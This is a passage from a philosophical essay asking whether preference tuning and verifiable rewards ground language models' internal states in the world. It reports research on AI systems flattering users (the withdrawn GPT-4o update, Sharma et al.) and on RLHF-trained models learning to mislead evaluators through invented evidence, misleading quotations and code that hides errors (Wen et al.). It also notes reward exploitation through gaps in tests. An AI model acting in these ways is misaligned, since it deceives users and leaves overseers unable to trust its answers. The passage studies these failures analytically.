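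This shows that the models used the states, but it falls short of the proposed test in two ways. Neither model had preference fine-tuning, so on Williams's account the researchers should have scored the answers by whether they were probable, not whether they were true. They also altered only the states' match with real geography, so the states' match with patterns in text might have mattered as much or more.

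In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was tuned on human preferences, found the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal features for Texas with features for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Goldstein and Levinstein cite this work as evidence that models combine separately stored facts. The experiment shows that an internal step affects the model's answer, but it does not compare the two correspondences.

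Even the full experiment might not show whether a tuned model is tracking how things are or what reliable sources say. The two hardly ever differ, so an arrangement that fitted the real capitals would fit the encyclopaedias just as well. The problem resembles Dretske's about the magnetic bacteria. Millikan's theory supports the view that the model tracks the facts, because true answers earned the reward, and agreeing with an encyclopaedia helped only when the encyclopaedia was right. A theory based only on what the network can respond to gives more support to the view that it tracks the encyclopaedias.

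### A connection that runs through the raters

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, disputes the fourth premise. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals, whose mistakes have direct consequences, as when a frog snaps at shadows and goes hungry. Cojocariu argues that a language model's training rewards adequate language. Any connection the model has to the world is inherited from its raters, whereas the frog's connection comes from its own interactions with flies.

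An intermediary does not by itself break the link. In Hermann's simulated rooms, a program decided whether the agent had reached the pencil, and the reward still depended on the pencil. The same can be true of a human rater. Someone who checks the capital of Australia before choosing an answer would have chosen differently if the capital had been different. (Someone who is mistaken, or whom the answer flatters, might not.)

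Cojocariu's objection is stronger when we look at the details of the training. In RLHF, raters judge only a sample of answers, and a reward model, a network trained on text and past choices, scores the rest. If Australia moved its capital after the raters had finished, the rewards would stay the same. The frog gets new evidence from every insect, while the tuned model depends on the world as it was when people made their judgements. This dependence seems sufficient for the fourth premise when facts change slowly, but it gives much less support to the idea that the model's states track what is happening now.

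### New states or old ones

The fifth premise says that tuning selects states for the information they carry. One might doubt this if the states already existed and tuning only changed how often the model uses them. The exact solution for RLHF seems to support this doubt, since it multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that depends on the reward, so an answer that was impossible before tuning remains impossible afterwards. But the solution describes only the outputs, and a network might need new internal states to work out which answers should get the larger factor.

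Studies of fine-tuned networks have found that tuning both reuses existing mechanisms and creates new ones. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a small model, GPT-2, to avoid toxic text. The training hardly changed the parts of the network that promoted toxic words. The model learned to bypass them instead, and the researchers could bring the toxic text back by making those parts easier to activate.

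In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Hongzhe Du and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activity of several models that separated true statements from false ones. This direction changed little during post-training, and the version from the original model could be used to influence the tuned one. The direction connected with refusing a request changed much more. In some models, safety-related wording also makes the last layers suppress an answer that the evidence supports, which seems to happen only after instruction training.

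Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a small Google model, Gemma 2, before and after its training as a chatbot, using a method that breaks the activity of both versions down into features. A few features seemed to belong only to the chatbot. One of them, a feature for false information, is closer to a new state. Chatbot training combines several methods, so preference fine-tuning may not have produced this feature.

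Much of what a tuned model uses to tell truth from falsehood therefore seems to come from pre-training. This doesn't refute the fifth premise, because an old part can acquire a new function. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal fly. Once selection began to preserve and reshape them because they helped with flight, flight became one of their functions too. Millikan's division between producer and consumer suggests how this could happen in a network. Tuning may leave a state unchanged but alter the later layers that use it, so that they now rely on it to give true answers.

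The premise requires that tuning favoured the state because of what it tracked. Accurate answers might instead win because they also tend to be more cautious in tone or more detailed. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested models tuned on preferences for factual answers and found that they improved little, at best, on data unlike the tuning data. If tuning had strengthened a general ability to track the facts, we would expect the improvement to carry over better. The result fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's restriction to subjects that the tuning covered, but it also fits the possibility that tuning selected some narrower proxy.

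A more direct test would be to tune two copies of the same model, one on judgements of accuracy and the other on judgements of style. If the fifth premise is right, states that carry information about the subject should influence the accuracy-tuned copy's answers more than the style-tuned copy's, and removing those states should reverse more of its improvement from tuning.

### Whether so small a change can make the difference

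Grindrod accepts that tuning might introduce a world-involving function but finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should decide whether a model's states are about anything. People began to ask whether language models mean what they produce because the models performed so impressively, and that performance comes mainly from pre-training. Before any tuning, GPT-3 outperformed earlier models that had been fine-tuned for particular tasks. Similarly, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's average score on a set of exams was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

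Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that Grindrod confuses how well a system performs with whether its states are about the world. Simple animals have states with content, while a complex system might produce impressive results without any. Fine-tuning can add little to a model's abilities and still introduce a standard by which its answers are true or false. They also note that fine-tuning has become much more important to models' abilities since they first wrote.

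The reply succeeds against the objection as Grindrod states it, because a small part of a system's history can matter a great deal to its function. A harder question is what the new content explains. If the model answered "Warsaw" before tuning and still does afterwards, using the same states, saying that those states are now about Poland does not help to explain the answer. Content explains more where tuning changed what the model does, as when it began to answer "Canberra" instead of "Sydney".

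Søgaard extends the worry to an extreme case, in which a pre-trained model already works so well that tuning changes none of its parameters. The original and tuned versions are then identical, yet on this theory only the tuned one refers to anything. If people shared copies of both online, some copies would refer and others would not, depending on which file they came from, which Søgaard considers absurd.

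RLHF can leave a model unchanged if it already gives the same good answer every time, because training then has no worse answers to discourage. DPO normally does change the model. Its formula starts at 50% for every pair, however strongly the model already favours the true answer, so the first step of training makes the model favour that answer even more. Where nothing changes, Coelho Mollo and Millière could also deny that any selection took place, and then neither version would gain grounding from the tuning.

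That does not fully remove the problem, because two different histories could still lead to the same parameters. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a model that, by an extraordinary coincidence, reaches the same parameters as a tuned model through pre-training alone. They accept that any states grounded by tuning in the first model would not be grounded in the second. The two models would behave identically despite this difference in content, as with the two identical CoinRun agents.

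On Grindrod's view, a chatbot's sentences can get their meaning from the language they belong to, whether or not the model's internal states are about anything. He draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between people who establish and maintain the use of a name through their dealings with its bearer and people who merely pick the name up. A chatbot could have picked up "Warsaw" in this second way. Its answer that Warsaw is the capital of Poland would then be about the city, and would be false if the capital had moved, even if no rater had ever judged an answer about Poland. This would explain why the chatbot's words refer, but it would not show that feedback had made any of the model's internal states refer.

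## When raters are wrong: truth or approval as what the training selects

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thought had gone wrong. Reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update made several changes, including a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting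 flattery. This was an early assessment, not the result of an experiment that removed one change at a time.

Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

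Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning agreement with users even when they are wrong. It is a problem for the argument that fine-tuning ties a chatbot's states to the world, which depends on raters preferring answers because they are true. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training may select states that track what people want to hear.

### The arithmetic of a shared mistake

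Raters can also mislead a model without wanting flattery. Suppose that four raters in five sincerely believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and choose "Sydney" over "Canberra" for that reason. The reward model learns the difference d between the scores of the two answers that best predicts these choices:

1 / (1 + e^−d) = 0.8, so d = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

Fine-tuning then multiplies the odds of the false answer by e^(d/β), where β is the weight on staying near the original model. With β = 1, the odds quadruple. If the model originally answered "Sydney" 60% of the time, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to 6 to 1, and it now answers "Sydney" 86% of the time.

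Hiring more raters from the same population does not help, since it only makes the estimate of ln 4 more precise. A smaller β makes the false answer more likely. A model that initially gave the two cities equal probability answers "Sydney" 80% of the time after training with β = 1, the same rate as the raters, and 94% of the time with β = 0.5.

Although most of what raters believe about such things is true, a model can win more comparisons by giving the popular answer than by giving the true one. Suppose 100 questions each have a true and a false answer. On 90 of them, four in five raters favour the true answer, and on the other ten, four in five favour the false one. A model that always gives the true answer wins an average of 74 comparisons with the rival answer, while one that always gives the popular answer wins an average of 80.

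The two models behave identically on 90 questions and differ on ten, where the popular answer always earns the reward. In CoinRun, a few levels with the coin away from the wall were enough to teach agents to go for the coin, because reaching the coin still earned the reward. Here the proxy, popular belief, earns the reward, so the more often it differs from the truth in the training data, the more strongly training favours it.

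### What raters prefer

How often this happens depends on what real raters choose. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first showed that the problem was common in chatbots of the time by testing five from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, the chatbots often went along with a user who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, even though they could name the right one when asked.

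The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and used these features in a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had chosen. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

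A more direct test used 266 misconceptions and compared different replies to a user who held each one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it favored the agreeable reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to an imaginary user, so they had no reason to feel flattered. But they could not look anything up, and some of the false replies convinced them.

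Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with users is often right, because users are often right themselves. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The model's judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched human judgments about 92% of the time. They applied this method to three collections of human preferences. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

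| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. HH-RLHF, part of which Sharma's team had analysed, shows a clear preference for agreement, though it is weaker where the user was wrong on a moral question. In Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries, the preference nearly disappears.

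Chatbot Arena may stand out because its raters are ordinary users who vote on answers to their own questions, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only played the part of a user. Someone who has described a quarrel from their own side may well vote for the answer that takes that side. This is a guess, since the collections differ in other ways too, but it fits OpenAI's trouble with the thumbs-up button, which also asks users to rate answers to their own questions.

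Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that people generally prefer flattery and so teach it to models. They also describe how a model could learn to agree too much from raters who are mostly right. If most users' claims in the data are valid, raters have good reason to prefer answers that agree with them, but the model may still learn that agreement itself earns reward. Agreement would then be a proxy for truth, just as reaching the end wall was a proxy for getting the coin.

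Some of the pressure towards agreement comes not from human ratings but from language models, which developers now often use to judge answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee's team picked 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make such a judge favour agreement. They trained a small model on criteria that stressed each value and on criteria that played it down. Stressing the values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. Stressing values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

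The researchers produced a larger effect without any training. When they put a description of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The facts were the same with or without the description, so these models' answers depended partly on who seemed to be asking.

### Higher approval without more correct answers

These studies measure what people prefer and how models behave, but the argument about grounding concerns what training on preferences changes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the effects of such training on approval and on correctness separately in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

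In one task, a model with seven billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes and one that had learned from people who judged this kind of argument without a time limit. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They did this to imitate human checkers, who typically tried only two or three simple tests.

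New evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training. They had three minutes for each argument and up to ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
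| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before. With the second reward model, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance. The model had learned to pick out misleading quotations, invent evidence and build consistent arguments for the wrong answer. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

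On Shea's theory, what a state represents depends on how the system produced the results that feedback reinforced. In the question-answering task, those results were arguments that the reward model scored highly. If training had strengthened states because they tracked the right answer, the model should have become more accurate, but its accuracy barely improved. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on preferences selects states for the information they carry about the world. That step in their argument fails in this case, even with the reward model trained on the judgments of people who were trying to identify the correct answer.

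The experiment shows that raters' good intentions are not enough to ensure that tuning on human judgements selects for truth. But the models were small, the evaluators were in a hurry, and the tasks were hard to check, so the result doesn't establish that such tuning always fails.

*Machine Bullshit* (Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who care about the truth and try to hide it, and bullshitters, who do not care whether what they say is true. The study compared what models told users with the probabilities the same models gave when asked directly whether the claims were true. After RLHF, the statements followed these probabilities less closely. This suggests that the training changed how the models used their estimates of the truth more than it changed the estimates themselves. Similarly, the chatbots in Sharma's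 study could name the poet whom they then failed to mention.

### What happens when accuracy earns the reward

The same methods can make models more accurate if the reward depends on accuracy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the models answered correctly more often. Since the models were able to improve, the fault was in what the reward measured.

Sharma and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their set of misconceptions. For each one, a model set up to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies, and a reward model picked the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred true replies did so about 25% of the time, presumably because few or none of the replies in those cases were true. The Claude 2 reward model also did better when the researchers added an opening exchange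 in which the user asked for truthful answers, so it could evidently distinguish true replies from false ones better than its usual scores suggested.

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) changed the model itself instead of picking the best of its replies. They built pairs of answers automatically, preferring the one whose claims agreed better with Wikipedia or the one whose claims the model was more confident about, and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. In short biographies, the tuned model made fewer than half as many factual errors as a version of the same model that Meta had tuned on human preferences.

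This supports the deliberately simple case that Coelho Mollo and Millière imagined, in which judges care only about accuracy. But Yuan and colleagues found that such gains carry over poorly to new kinds of questions, and Wikipedia is itself a record of what its editors believe. A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the tuned states are about the world.

### The case that tuning targets human belief

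*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, defends this sceptical position on teleosemantic grounds. According to the paper, after pre-training alone, a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together. It holds that fine-tuning then shifts what they represent towards human beliefs, which reach the model through texts and annotators' judgements of its answers.

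Raters who believed that Canberra was Australia's capital rewarded "Canberra", and raters who believed it was Sydney rewarded "Sydney". Agreement with the raters' beliefs explains both rewards, while truth explains only the first. For a teleosemanticist such as Millikan, a state's content depends on the condition that its past successes required. If success means approval, that condition seems to be that the raters believed the answer.

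Cojocariu points out that a rater compares an answer with her own beliefs, and that only a number enters the model. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can alter both the training texts and the ratings as they please, so nothing in principle guarantees that the model stays connected to the facts.

The two views disagree about when the model is wrong. If its state is about Australia, "Sydney" is a mistake no matter how many raters like it. If its state is about what people believe, "Sydney" is correct wherever most people believe it, and answering "Canberra" there would be a mistake.

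Even if the sceptic is right, states with the function of matching people's beliefs would still be grounded. Those beliefs are outside the text, just as cities are, so a function of matching them depends on how things are outside the text. But the states would be grounded in the wrong things for a user who wants to know about Australia.

Quentin Ruyant reaches a related conclusion by a different route in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* He treats a language model as something like a map or a scientific model, which people use to learn about something else, and asks what determines the thing it represents. Resemblance can't be enough, because an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. The user's intentions can't be enough either, because someone who uses that map to get around Brussels is misusing it. Ruyant therefore appeals to norms of appropriate use, which the makers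 or an established practice can set.

He concludes that a language model represents a class of "appropriate" texts that its makers have constructed. The makers filter out some training text, for example by removing pages with blacklisted words, and use reward models to steer the rest. A chatbot's answer is then an invented member of that class, and talking to the chatbot means taking part in a fiction.

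This fits the GPT-4o episode, since OpenAI had changed what counted as an appropriate answer and then changed it back. But Ruyant is asking what the whole model represents for its users, which leaves open what its internal states are about. A novelist's page about Lisbon is also acceptable text, and she may have needed many true beliefs about the city to write it. His appeal to practice might even count against him. Millions of people now consult chatbots to find things out, with the makers' encouragement, and if that practice sets a norm, it is that the answers should be true.

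### Raters' beliefs depend on the world

The most natural reply to the sceptic is that facts influence what raters believe. Most people who believe that Canberra is Australia's capital do so because it is, having learned it from maps, lessons and news reports. The rewards they give therefore also depend on which city is the capital. *Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further, arguing that when feedback rewards truthfulness, truth becomes part of the standard for whether the model's internal states are correct, and that those states can then count as beliefs.

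Whether this works depends on the claim. If the facts had been different, raters would have chosen differently on claims they can check, such as whether a recipe works or what a short document says, but not on popular misconceptions. People who believe Sydney is the capital of Australia do so partly because it is the largest city, but they would believe it wherever the government sat. The long passages in Wen's experiment had the same problem for a different reason. The evaluators had the evidence but not enough time to use it, so their verdicts depended heavily on how convincing the argument was.

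One of Cojocariu's own examples helps show the reply at its best. He imagines settlers on Mars whose language model, brought from Earth, keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air because it reflects texts about Earth. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model tracks text and not the world. But if the settlers start rating its answers, they will reject this advice because the air outside would kill them, and further tuning will make the model stop giving it. The ratings pass on facts about Mars because living there keeps the settlers' beliefs about it accurate. If the settlers also shared a false theory about how Mars formed, their ratings would pass that on just as efficiently.

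### People learn from testimony too

People also get most of their knowledge from others, and nobody concludes from this that their thoughts are about other people's beliefs. A pupil who believes her teacher's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia has a false belief about Australia, not a true belief about the teacher.

Cojocariu compares a language model to a map drawn from other maps by someone who has never visited the place. The comparison can be used against him, because a copied map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon, and it is wrong about Lisbon if it repeats an earlier mapmaker's error. But the copyist intends to draw Lisbon, and the model's training has to supply that kind of aim.

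Testimony therefore answers only half of the sceptic's argument. It shows that information about a city can reach a system through other people and still be about the city, but not that training favoured a state for carrying that information. The pupil wants to know what the capital is, and she can discover the teacher's mistake by checking an atlas or trying to visit parliament. During preference tuning, the model has no such independent check on its raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in their blog post that complete dependence on human go-betweens differs substantially from the biological case.

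However, the model has also learned from a great deal of pre-training text, including encyclopaedias, official documents and articles that correct popular mistakes. It can learn from these both that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that many people think Sydney is. It can therefore represent a fact separately from what people believe about it, even where its raters confuse the two. Tuning then affects whether it answers with the fact or the belief.

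### Every selection process works through something nearer

Selection never acts on a distant target directly. The frog's detector responds to light on the retina, and nourishment in the gut kept frogs alive. A defender of the view that training selects for truth can argue that if we still say the detector represents prey, we should not object to a reward that depends on the truth through raters' beliefs. Neander's principle for animals would then apply to training as well, and training would have favoured states that matched the raters' beliefs as a means of matching the facts.

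The comparison holds only while something penalises a mismatch between the nearer thing and the target. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets goes hungry. Papineau's vervet monkeys benefit from looking up at an eagle call only when there is an eagle. When a rater approves a false answer, usually neither the rater nor the model is penalised. The reward follows the rater's belief even when that belief is false, so it is hard to describe matching the belief as merely a means to matching the truth.

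Here too it matters whether someone can check the claim. A rater who tries a recipe before judging it will give a lower reward if the recipe fails, but if nobody tests the answer, it can be rewarded for winning approval whether or not it is true.

Correction can also come after training, from people other than the raters. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update after users and staff noticed within days that its answers were flattering. This was a crude form of selection among versions of a model, like the SayCan team's choice of which robot skills to keep. But flattery is easy to notice, and a version that was confidently wrong about ancient history might have stayed in use much longer.

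In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) offer a different defence. They argue that a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal, so truth doesn't have to be the target. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people track the truth about many things because it is useful. A model trained to win approval may need to work out what is true for the same reason. It would have to know the right answer to please raters who check, and it could adjust that answer for raters who hold a known misconception.

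This seems to me the best reply for internal states, and it fits the chatbots that could identify the poet and the models whose estimates survived RLHF. It is a weaker reply for the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that an internal state counts as belief-like only to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used in producing the output. When a model gives a sycophantic answer, it may have an accurate internal state but not use it to produce that answer.

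### From claims that raters checked to claims they could not

Developers train a model on a mixture of claims, and the model must then answer questions that no rater saw. The content of its states on those questions depends on what it learned from the checked claims. Suppose that rewards for correct recipes and accurate summaries strengthened a general state that marks statements as true or false. When the model uses that state to answer a question about ancient history, the state may still have the function of tracking truth, even though no rater knew any ancient history. Hill's agents similarly used a general procedure, shaped by earlier rewards, to give "dax" a new meaning in each episode. But the checked claims might instead have strengthened a state that marks statements as convincing. That state would have earned nearly the same rewards, and yet the two states could easily give different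 answers about ancient history.

Researchers could test which of these happened by using raters whose mistakes they already know. They could tune a model on the choices of people who believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, then ask it questions that nobody rated, such as where the Australian parliament meets or which city to fly to for a meeting with the prime minister's staff. If the model answered "Sydney" every time, the tuning would have changed what it treats as the facts about Australia. If it answered "Sydney" to the question the raters had seen and "Canberra" to the others, it would have learned to give the answer the raters approve of.

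## Language models rewarded by tests, tools and later events

Developers now train language models heavily on tasks where a program can check the result, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A human rater may approve a false answer because it sounds right, but broken code fails its tests even if the model's explanation of it is convincing. The reward may depend on anything from a number in a file to an event that happens weeks after the model answers, and what it depends on affects what the model's states can come to be about.

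### Sampled answers and an automatic check

The best-known description of the method comes from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started with a model that had gone through pre-training only, and gave it no examples of good reasoning to imitate. For each question, training went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning first and its final answer in a marked place.
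2. A program scored the answers. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with the correct one. For programming problems, it ran the code on a set of test cases. Following the required format also earned a reward.
3. Training made answers that scored above the group's average more probable, and answers below it less probable.

The size of the adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

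Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format, and a correct answer scores one point more than a wrong one. If four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. If 15 are correct, the one wrong answer has −3.87. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

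During training, the model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became longer, and it increasingly checked earlier steps or tried a second approach, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for these problems because they had observed that large-scale training tends to exploit their flaws. They used such models only in the last 400 training steps of the finished chatbot, to make it more helpful.

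Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found that this kind of training works only if the original model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. This may be because, under the formula, the model learns nothing from a group of 16 wrong answers. Like preference fine-tuning, then, this training mostly selects from what the model already learned in pre-training on text.

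The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as a common part of fine-tuning. The Chinese company Xiaomi used 1,568 tasks in each step of this training, with 16 attempts at each task, according to its report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). This stage cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models. The tasks included repairing software, working with office documents and databases, and designing web pages.

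The checks have also become more complex since DeepSeek-R1. In Xiaomi's office tasks, code checks results such as database values, while a language model grades anything more open-ended, so part of the reward again depends on judgment.

### From an answer key to a running program

The simplest check compares the model's answer with a stored one. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes this as replacing the reward model's score in RLHF with a function that equals 1 if the model's answer y matches the stored answer y*, and 0 otherwise. If the stored answer is 42 but the correct solution is 24, training favours 42. The stored answer still records a human judgement, but the person who wrote it usually worked the problem out, and a persuasive argument cannot change it.

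A proof checker removes some of this dependence. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system. The proof system tests the proof itself, so it can accept one that no person has thought of. But neither kind of check depends on the facts about any particular place, so training on mathematics alone would do little to connect the word "Warsaw" with a city.

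When a test program runs the model's code, the reward depends on what happens outside the model. Suppose a state in the network marks a loop as certain to finish. If the loop never finishes, the program hangs and the answer gets no reward. Training of this kind can therefore give a state the function of tracking a small part of the world outside the model, namely what a piece of code will do on a computer.

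But tests cover only some of what a program does. If the tests for a sorting program contain only short lists, a model can still earn the full reward for a program that fails on long ones. Xiaomi's researchers searched for gaps like this by having one agent attempt each task four times and another compare the results with the task description. The second agent flagged wrong solutions that had passed and correct ones that had failed.

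In another set of tasks, the model had to find an input that triggered a particular known bug. Complex programs can crash in dozens of other ways, so a reward for any crash would have favoured the easiest one to cause. The reward therefore required the type of error and its location in the code to match the original bug report. This meant the model could not succeed through a proxy, in this case any other crash, much as moving the coin removed a proxy in CoinRun.

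### Live websites and laboratories

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use real websites. At each step, the model received a screenshot and text about the state of the browser, and it could click, type, scroll or open a new tab. It first imitated 412 successful examples from a larger model, then practised about 2,200 tasks through reinforcement learning. After this training, it completed 67% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test on live sites.

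The model's actions affected computers that its developers didn't control. But its reward came from a second language model, usually GPT-4.1, which judged each attempt from the instruction, the final answer, recent screenshots and a log of the actions. If the model had put the wrong kettle in a shopping basket and the judge had missed the error, the attempt would have received the same reward as a correct one.

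*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) instead uses artificial websites and bases the reward on the site's own stored data, so choosing the wrong kettle would earn nothing, however convincing the page looked. But the site isn't connected to a real shop, and it is often hard to have both a realistic environment and a reliable check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) also notes that a reward based on an old saved copy of the web can favour an outdated fact. If Poland had moved its capital after the copy date, the answer "Warsaw" would still earn the reward.

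In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), reinforcement learning in artificial laboratory environments raised a nine-billion-parameter model's success on new tasks of the same type from 22% to 72%. On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, the trained model scored 0.605, while a faster commercial model with a generous allowance of text scored 0.849. The rewards depended on the rules of the artificial laboratory. If those rules are wrong about a chemical, training will favour states that fit the rules rather than the chemical, just as Hermann's agents learned about virtual pencils.

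Real experiments are slow and expensive. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in machine learning research, where an experiment means training another model. A network predicts how much each proposed experiment would improve results, and this prediction serves as the reward. The researchers periodically run some of the experiments and use the results to correct the predictor. A reward model in RLHF is also a substitute, in its case for human judgments, but this predictor is corrected using the results of experiments.

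### Forecasts scored by the event

A forecast can earn a reward that depends on an event nobody could have checked when the model answered. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, and chose a random date for each while betting was still open. The model received the question with news headlines from before that date and gave a probability p. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error:

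R = −(p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This rule encourages honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, and 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

The researchers trained the model on each question only once, in date order, because models trained on repeated questions learned the outcomes. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They tested the resulting models on 1,265 later questions, after removing any whose headlines revealed information from after the forecast date. The trained model's score combines seven forecasts for each question.

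| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities differ from how often the events happened. The trained model beat o1, a leading model at the time, but bettors on Polymarket did much better than either.

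The way training used the reward also affected the forecasts. With DeepSeek's formula for the advantage, which divides by the standard deviation, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without this division, the figure fell to 7.9%. The division had shrunk the large penalties for rare, confident mistakes, and those penalties should have taught the model to be cautious. Training on the same questions and events can therefore produce quite different dispositions.

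These forecasts make a good case that a model can have states about events in the world. On Millikan's theory, a state that leads the model to give an event a high probability represents that the event will happen, because such forecasts earned a high reward only when the event happened. Neander's theory doesn't allow this, since a future event can't cause a present state, though she applies the theory only to perception. What counts as a mistake is also less clear. If the model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good. An error shows up only over many forecasts, for example when events the model called 70% likely happen only half the time.

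A model can also earn the reward by recalling an event instead of predicting it. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) gave two GPT-6 models only the text and end dates of Polymarket questions. For most questions from the test period, the models responded that they knew the outcome, and about 98% of the outcomes they gave in those cases were correct. Rewarding such a model on those questions could improve its recall instead of its forecasting. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by using a continuing stream of questions about events that have not yet happened.

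Some researchers use market prices instead of outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats prices as the best available estimate of an event's unknown probability. A model rewarded for matching prices would track what traders think, just as a chatbot may track what raters think. But traders lose money when they are wrong, so their opinions are connected to events in a way that a rater's approval often isn't.

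### Rewards drawn from consequences

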